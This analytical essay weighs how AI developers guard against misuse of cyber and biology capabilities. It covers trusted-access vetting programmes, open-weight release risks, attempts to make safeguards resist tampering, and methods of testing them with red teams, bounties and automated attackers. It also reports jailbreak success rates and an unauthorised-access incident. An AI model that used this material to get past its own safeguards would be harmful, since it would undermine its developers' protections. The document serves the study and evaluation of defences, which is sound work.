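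Still, a floor has a practical advantage over the added-danger standard. Under a floor, other developers have to follow when one improves its defences, whereas under an added-danger standard, a developer that falls behind gives the others an excuse to relax theirs. The July results for Grok 4.5 could give its developer a reason to improve, but they could also give a competitor with a clause about rivals a reason to relax its own safeguards.

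### Attackers who switch models

FAR.AI argues for a minimum standard of safeguards on the grounds that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another. Repeated attempts may exhaust the attacker or attract attention, but if one capable model is easy to break, strong safeguards on the others achieve little.

If attackers can switch freely between models, the risk depends on the most capable model they can break. A badly guarded model is harmless if it can't help with anything dangerous. Suppose three models could give an attacker 10, 8 and 5 units of help if their safeguards failed. If only the best model's safeguards hold, attackers get 8 units instead of 10. If only the second model's safeguards hold, attackers still get 10. One model's safeguards therefore reduce the available help only if that model is the most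 capable, and only by its lead over the best model that attackers can break.

The most capable model will not necessarily be well guarded. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk based on AISI's testing, Davies reported that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the gains in safety to engineering work. These results are from an earlier generation of models, but they are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5, a new flagship, had poor safeguards in most domains.

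FAR.AI's data can't show how much attackers gain by switching models, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but didn't directly test whether they were accurate or how much they would help. An attacker might get many answers from Grok 4.5 and still fail at something they could have done with Fable 5's help. Switching also takes effort, since the attacker has to find out which model's safeguards are weak. But a banned attacker may be able to start over with another company, because each developer monitors only its own traffic.

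The unit example also assumes that every unit of help is equally valuable. If an attack needed 9 units, safeguards on the best model would prevent it even if the 8-unit model had no safeguards. The leading developer's safeguards therefore matter most for harms that only its model makes possible, and they prevent those harms only until a competitor with weaker safeguards catches up.

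## The view that the most dangerous capabilities should go only to vetted users

A developer with the leading model can also offer the model's most dangerous abilities only to people it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. Supporters argue that for some abilities no filter on a public service can be good enough, so the developer should find out who is asking and what they have permission to do.

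### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

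Anthropic feared that such skills would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive. But it says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, and elsewhere in the card it judged catastrophic risks to be low overall. The decision was discretionary, so another company with the same written policy could have released the model without violating that policy.

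Anthropic instead gave access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. They included eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

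On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model. They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

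Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine them first on a less risky Opus model. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed. One week later, it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

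The two statements are probably compatible. The June announcement described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were not precise. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its public models as blocking "most cyber work". The public could use a Mythos-class model for other purposes, but most of the abilities that had worried Anthropic in April remained blocked.

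### One model behind two sets of safeguards

In April, people who had not been vetted could not send requests to Mythos Preview without breaking in. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June, anyone who pays for Fable has been using the same underlying model as vetted Mythos customers, and only the safeguards keep them from using its hacking skills. A universal jailbreak of Fable in cybersecurity would therefore give an attacker much of what a Mythos customer has.

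Anyone who believes that no public filter is enough should therefore prefer the April arrangement to the present one. Vetting now has the more modest role of making a crude filter tolerable. Anthropic can block most security work on Fable because professionals who need that help can get it elsewhere.

Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has combined Glasswing with an older scheme for the company's weaker models. OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as "identity and trust-based" and now runs under the name Daybreak.

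| Tier | Who can apply | What approval opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
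| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2, and access to specialised cyber models |

The checks become stricter with each tier. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work, according to its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. An organisation's in-house red team must also show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier. For individual access to Daybreak, OpenAI requires identity verification and extra account security, including a physical security key.

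Approved users still face some restrictions. Anthropic forbids some activities in all tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and its biology safeguards stay on. Approved OpenAI users get fewer refusals only after they switch Daybreak on. OpenAI also requires more vetting for stronger models. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, and even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

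Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff can review what the automated systems flag. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention keep that exemption in the programme. Anthropic loosens the real-time blocks for them as well, so it has to rely more on having chosen the right customers.

Neither company's guide gives the number of users enrolled. Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized tier, so if each of the roughly 200 organisations filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the loosest restrictions.

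The biology programmes are smaller. In June, Anthropic announced one for a small number of life scientists, who would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry blocks but with its cyber blocks. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserved its most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

### When the government approved the customers

For a short time in 2026, OpenAI limited an entire model to vetted users. In June, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

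About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the order that had forced Anthropic to take its models offline.

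OpenAI complied but objected. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July, with vetting only for the most sensitive capabilities. The preview is a poor template for a lasting trusted-access policy because it also shut out everyone who wanted the model for work unrelated to weapons or hacking.

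### What a name adds to a request

The best argument for vetting is that a user's identity and authorisation provide information that the text of a request does not. Someone breaking into a bank's network may use the same commands whether the bank hired them to test its security or they are committing a crime.

Suppose that 1 in 100 people who ask a model to confirm that a flaw is exploitable are attackers, and that they word their requests exactly as defenders do. However many requests a filter that reads only the text lets through, 1 in 100 of them will still come from an attacker. But if vetting approves 90% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, only about 1 in 4,500 approved users will be an attacker.

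These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 2%. An amateur may well fail an identity check or not want to hand over a passport, but an intelligence service can register a company and hire certified staff. If half the attackers got through, about 1 in 180 approved users would be an attacker, and those attackers would tend to be the most capable ones.

Vetting also makes bans more effective, because an attacker who needs a new verified identity after each ban will soon run out of identities. A security firm has a reason to supervise its staff, because it needs access for its business and could lose it.

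### A head start for defenders

Releasing a model to defenders first can also give them time to repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). So far, more than 33,000 of the flaws have been rated critical or high severity.

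Finding a flaw, however, protects no one until someone fixes it and users install the fix. By June, Anthropic thought the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models found. According to CyberScoop, a report by the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Writing about Glasswing in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

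The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which has similar skills, to the public in September, five months after the Mythos announcement. Astra was released with safeguards, but Anthropic worried that some other developer would release such a model without them.

So the delay was useful, but much less than the number of flaws found would suggest. The argument is even weaker in biology, because software companies can send out a repair within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. The case for a biology programme therefore has to rest mainly on the claim that vetting keeps the wrong people out.

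### Who decides, and who has to wait

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised the main political objection about a week after the Mythos announcement, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security). He objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people who had no say would be harmed by its mistakes. The piece accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and calls early access for the largest software vendors sensible because they could patch first.

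Schneier also doubted that 50 companies had the right knowledge. He expected Mythos Preview to do best on widely used software similar to its training code, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there, while most defenders with the same knowledge had no access to it.

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organisations, and independent researchers can now apply for the Defense tier. Published criteria also improve on the process in the spring, when organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. But Anthropic still makes the rules and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. It also has a commercial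 interest in selective access, which lets a company earn money from abilities it considers too dangerous to sell openly.

Involving the US government gives Americans some public oversight of the top-tier decisions, but a hospital in Brazil has no more say over US officials than over Anthropic. Schneier proposed internationally coordinated auditing, mandatory disclosure of figures such as false-alarm rates, and funded access for academics. These measures would let outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous enough to withhold. Outsiders had reason to question this in April, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, although a known flaw is easier to find than an unknown one.

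Published rules can still exclude foreign and small defenders. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean an honest security team can be turned down because of the country it works in. Small testing firms can qualify for the Red Team tier without a major accreditation, but they need at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration.

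### Stolen access and dishonest insiders

Vetting a customer does not guarantee that only the customer uses the model. In April, a group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group used information from an earlier leak to guess the model's location. It had reportedly used the model continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks.

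Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 organisations, but outsiders got in through a supplier. No harm was reported, but the breach counts seriously against the strictest form of access control. The programme's current rules address this kind of risk by limiting the number of users, requiring short-lived access keys and, in the upper tiers, requiring background checks. Anthropic relies on organisations themselves to attest that they have many of these controls in place.

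The April case involved people without approval, so it provides little evidence of how often approved users abuse their access. Outsiders would struggle to find out because an approved tester who attacks a system without permission may produce the same records as one doing their job, and only the company and its customer can see those records. A developer that wants credit for vetting should publish how many approved users it has investigated and removed.

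### Can vetting reach enough people?

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations in the programme's first eight weeks. At that pace, admitting 200,000 would take more than 150 years.

The October tiers are meant to speed up vetting. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, compared with two weeks for Red Team, where high demand is already causing delays. A two-day check can confirm an applicant's identity but reveals little about their intentions, so Anthropic gives the Defense tier less access. The capabilities that most need vetting are therefore still the ones it can offer to the fewest people.

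Another approach is to give customers the model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos runs in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 this way in Claude Security, which scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs.

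This could reach far more defenders than individual vetting, including small companies with no security staff to vet. It would still need checks, because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use a detailed report of its flaws. It also wouldn't help professionals who need to direct the model themselves, such as testers who must prove that a flaw is exploitable before its owner will pay to fix it.

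## The view that wide access protects more than it endangers

Vetting makes most defenders wait for access while other companies' models gain the same capabilities. Some people conclude that robust safeguards should not be a strict condition for release. They argue that broad access helps the people who maintain and defend software, and that society will have to cope with these capabilities even if one company withholds them.

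Most people who hold this view want some safeguards. They disagree with holders of the other views about how much a release should depend on safeguards and how much effort should go into defences outside the model.

### The case for letting everyone in

OpenAI made a moderate version of this argument for GPT-5.6. Its tests suggested that the models were better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, giving everyone the same model helps defenders more than attackers, at least for a while. OpenAI called this "an opportunity that may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". OpenAI still wanted strong safeguards, and said that those on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones.

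The opportunity did narrow two months later, when GPT-6 Astra was building working exploits for unknown flaws. An argument that depends on a gap between two skills has to be rechecked for each new model.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, take the argument further. One is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually. The company also says K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities are behind those of closed models that have been public for at least three months.

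But safeguards on those closed models block much of the public's use of their hacking skills. An open model can therefore add danger even if it is weaker than its closed rivals, because it can give attackers hacking skills they couldn't freely use before.

A third group focuses on society's defences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on aligning models or limiting their spread. "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central," they write.

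*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is an earlier statement of this position. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Adaptive measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these might be, respectively, laws that deter attackers, software updates that keep them out, and backups that let the hospital keep treating patients. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes safeguards on models as "neither mandatory nor failsafe", so they can't replace such measures.

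Some governments seem to have reached a similar conclusion about cybersecurity. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious users.

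If a capability will spread, that is a good reason to prepare for it but a much weaker reason to release it without safeguards, because preparing takes time and an early release leaves less time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute this, and they want a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is one part.

### What remains after a download

Most of the safeguards described so far work only if the developer runs the model. Once someone has a copy on their own machines, the developer can't screen their requests, review their activity or ban them. It also can't withdraw or repair the model, because the old copies still work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

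A released model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but anyone who has the weights can often remove them easily. Some recent open models have few refusals to remove. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

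Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026 and can build complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple attacks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result fits what SaferAI found with the previous version.

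Open weights can also make misuse cheaper. AISI tested models on simulated attacks on computer networks and estimated that a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker running a model privately can repeat failed attempts without risking a ban.

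Defenders also benefit from the features of open models. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to a supplier, and no company can later change the model or take it away. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, as AISI does in some of its safety work.

### Protection that might survive alteration

If outside controls disappear and refusals are removed, the remaining option is to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

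The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. An attacker with enough data and computing power could presumably still succeed, but would need to gather the very material they wanted from the model.

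There are two reasons for caution. A filtered model could still use dangerous information it received in the conversation, such as from a search tool, so filtering protects least when the information is easy to find elsewhere. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, and a model that large may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

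Another approach is to train a finished model so that later attempts to alter it fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues exposed a model to simulated tampering during training and reported that its protections survived hundreds of retraining steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make the protection collapse. An attacker may choose any form of retraining, so a defence that holds only under its designers' test conditions offers little assurance.

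In 2026, Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a far larger model, this time on cybersecurity. Kimi had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, and the company traced this to security material in the later training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then asked the model to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux.

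| Version of K3.1 Pro | Exploit tasks solved within three attempts | Tasks not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Security data kept | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Security data removed, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved four in five tasks. Maier considers the comparison rare and useful, but the result more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. The company used an internal benchmark, and its figures don't cover attempts to train the lost skill back in.

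Moonshot's result may be weaker partly because it removed the data late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had probably already learned from security material. The subject of the removed data probably matters too. Much of what *Deep Ignorance* removed was specialised knowledge, which a model can lack and still be useful. Exploiting software takes the same skills as writing and debugging it, and a developer can't filter those out of a coding model.

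Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would alter them and tested how dangerous the result could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training one version to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks, with access to web browsing, and another to excel at hacking exercises. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" in both fields. The altered gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

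This is the right test for an open-weight release, because it measures the model that an attacker could end up with. But it can only support the argument that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. It can't justify releasing the weights of a model such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rates "High" in both fields before anyone alters it. The result can also become outdated, because attackers may later find better ways to train gpt-oss or better tools to connect to it, and OpenAI can't recall the copies.

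### How far behind open models are

If safeguards on open models don't last, those on closed models delay the spread of a capability only until an open model catches up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay on an index of general benchmarks. He takes an open model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

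Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. For someone preparing for a capability to spread, the 64 days matter more than the later figure, because after that time anyone could download a model that matched Claude Fable 5.1's score. That was faster than the average lag of four months that the research group Epoch AI, using a different index, has found for the best open models since January 2026.

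The delay in cybersecurity is longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. The tests differ, so these figures don't show that the gap has widened again since the summer.

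AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, so getting through one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

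None of these measures can predict when the next open model will appear or how good it will be. But a developer deciding whether its safeguards are good enough can reasonably assume they will matter for some months, and consider what defenders will do in that time.

### What six months are worth in cybersecurity

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an open model that it considers similarly capable appeared in August. The delay helped only to the extent that users installed fixes for the flaws Anthropic's partners were finding.

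Suppose defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, and an open model with the same skills is released after six months. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw in a target, so the last column is for a system that started with five flaws.

| Share fixed each month | Flaws still open after six months | Chance that at least one of five is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | more than 99% |
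| 10% | 53% | 98% |
| 30% | 12% | 47% |
| 50% | 2% | 8% |

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed nearly half of all flaws after six months, but almost every such system will still be open to attack. A six-month delay therefore helps an organisation a great deal if it installs updates promptly, and very little if it doesn't. The rates are invented, and the table overstates the danger because it assumes that the attacker can find and use every remaining flaw.

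Fixing flaws can help attackers. A browser maker usually publishes the corrected code some time before users receive the update, and anyone can study the code in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have used these exploits to steal files and saved passwords from users who merely visited a malicious page.

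So a rush of repairs also gives attackers many openings, and defenders gain the full benefit only if updates reach users quickly. Software distributors can act on this problem. That gives some support to the call for resilience, because faster updates would protect Firefox's users against every model, including those with no safeguards.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in favour of open models, has tried to judge from events how dangerous the spread has been. In early autumn, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing risk rather than a sudden change in kind.

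A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In his follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry works. He also points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

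The October disclosures don't settle the question. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed, so both successful defence and growing danger would produce a wave of disclosures. Better evidence would be the number of break-ins that used AI-discovered flaws, and whether they involved open or closed models.

The resilience argument is also weaker if defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues think that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, limits how fast AI transforms society. This should slow both sides, but a small criminal group can adopt a new model in a week, while a hospital may need months to replace an old system. If institutions adapt slowly, the time that safeguards give them to prepare becomes more valuable, and cutting it short becomes harder to justify.

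### Why biology is different

Wide access offers less protection in biology than in software. When a model finds a software flaw, the owner can use the same discovery to repair it. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus isn't enough to work out how to make a population immune to it. A model can also help design vaccines, but a vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anyone.

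The fastest vaccine development so far took nearly 11 months. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Mass vaccination could not start until then, and the wait was longer than any of the recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. An international effort now aims to cut the time to 100 days, but the vaccine would still work against one virus, and an attacker could choose another.

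Better air filtration, stocks of protective equipment, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA work against many pathogens. Society could build up these defences before an attack, and they would also help against natural outbreaks. But refitting buildings takes years, so a delay of a few months matters mainly for measures that are nearly ready. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could plausibly extend their screening in that time.

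A supporter of wide access could reply that biological attacks still take long, skilled laboratory work, and that an open model doesn't provide a laboratory. This makes an immediate wave of attacks unlikely, but it is less reassuring over several years, because people can keep a downloaded model and keep trying.

The evidence on open models' biological abilities is also thinner. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, but AISI's estimates cover only hacking, and it warns against applying them to other fields. But *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering training data may work better for biology. A developer of open models could leave out much of the most dangerous biology with little loss to most users, whereas removing hacking skill would also remove much of what programmers want.

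The two fields therefore call for different decisions about the same model. In cybersecurity, a developer can loosen safeguards as defenders install fixes, and has a reason to do so because very many organisations need the help. In biology, far fewer people need the most dangerous help, so vetting them is more practical, and no update will make that help safe to give to the public.

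## What attempts to break safeguards can prove

Whether to give the public access to a model's capabilities depends partly on how much anyone can learn by attacking its safeguards. If tests can show that the safeguards take months to break, a developer can reasonably release a dangerous model based on those results. Otherwise, vetting users and preparing society for misuse both look more attractive.

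A successful attack proves at least that somebody with the attacker's skill and access can break this version of the system. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the testers may have been unlucky, unskilled or short of time. Most of the disagreement is about failed attacks, since developers cite these when they release a model.

### From a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes that developers work through five steps:

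1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For example, a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
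3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can come from red teams, fixed test sets or automated attacks, and outsiders should either produce it or check what the developer produced.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were strong at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it.

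AISI also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

Setting the requirement before testing matters because the developer then can't adjust it to fit the results. Companies publish much more about their evidence than about their requirements. OpenAI wanted attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and AISI's testers often needed only hours. If OpenAI had publicly required the safeguards to withstand 100 hours of expert work with inside information, the system would have failed. Because it had published no such figure, OpenAI could treat the jailbreaks as faults to repair before launch.

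The five steps don't supply that figure either. A developer could set a very weak requirement, meet it, and complete the whole process.

### What each kind of test misses

A fixed test set is a list of harmful requests, sometimes combined with known jailbreaks, that testers run in the same way on every model. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so testers can quickly check whether an update has broken a safeguard. But defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt their methods.

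Fixed tests also become too easy. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, so the test could no longer distinguish these classifiers from better ones. An outside partner had already sent Fable 5 single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and according to Anthropic the model complied with none. That is good evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who tries a published jailbreak and gives up when it fails.

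OpenAI's set of jailbreak prompts has a related weakness, because the prompts came from attacks on earlier models. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.8%, both far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026). A fairer comparison would let the attackers write new prompts for each model.

Automated attackers can do this, and they can make far more attempts than people can. Gray Swan's attacker tried to get Fable 5.1 to answer 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. In 24 other scenarios, each with a piece of flawed code, it got no working exploit. But an automated attacker is limited by its search method, and may try many variations on one idea while missing a different idea that a person would find quickly.

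Expert red teams can supply the missing ideas, but they usually have little time, and the developer chooses and pays many of them. OpenAI has used some of the same firms for several launches, and points out that the firms learn its systems and improve their attacks. This probably makes them better testers than newcomers, although they may also keep returning to the weaknesses they know.

A public bounty brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. But participants decide how long to work, so the total hours can include many brief visits. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for much more elsewhere, such as to a criminal gang, also has little reason to report it for the prize.

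Grey-box access gives testers inside information that an ordinary attacker lacks. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance, and models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the safety monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI switched off selected protections so testers could probe parts of the system separately. Separate testing is valuable in a layered system because one strong layer can hide a weakness in another until somebody gets past the strong one.

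A grey-box test can't show how long an outsider would take to find a jailbreak. Developers reasonably expect an outsider to take longer than the testers, who have inside information. But once somebody has found a jailbreak, other people may be able to use it without that information, so the testers' advantage matters less if jailbreaks leak or attackers sell them.

Any test result covers only the kind of harm the testers tried to cause. Davies described one model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had put most of their effort into blocking the biological requests. A system card can therefore correctly report strong safeguards even when people post jailbreaks of the same model online within the day.

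### The record so far

Anthropic's first large trials of Constitutional Classifiers, in 2024 and early 2025, show how results can change from one test to the next, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The revised system blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, so the two trials tested different defences.

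Late that year, AISI reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The safeguards had improved, but their strength varied between companies.

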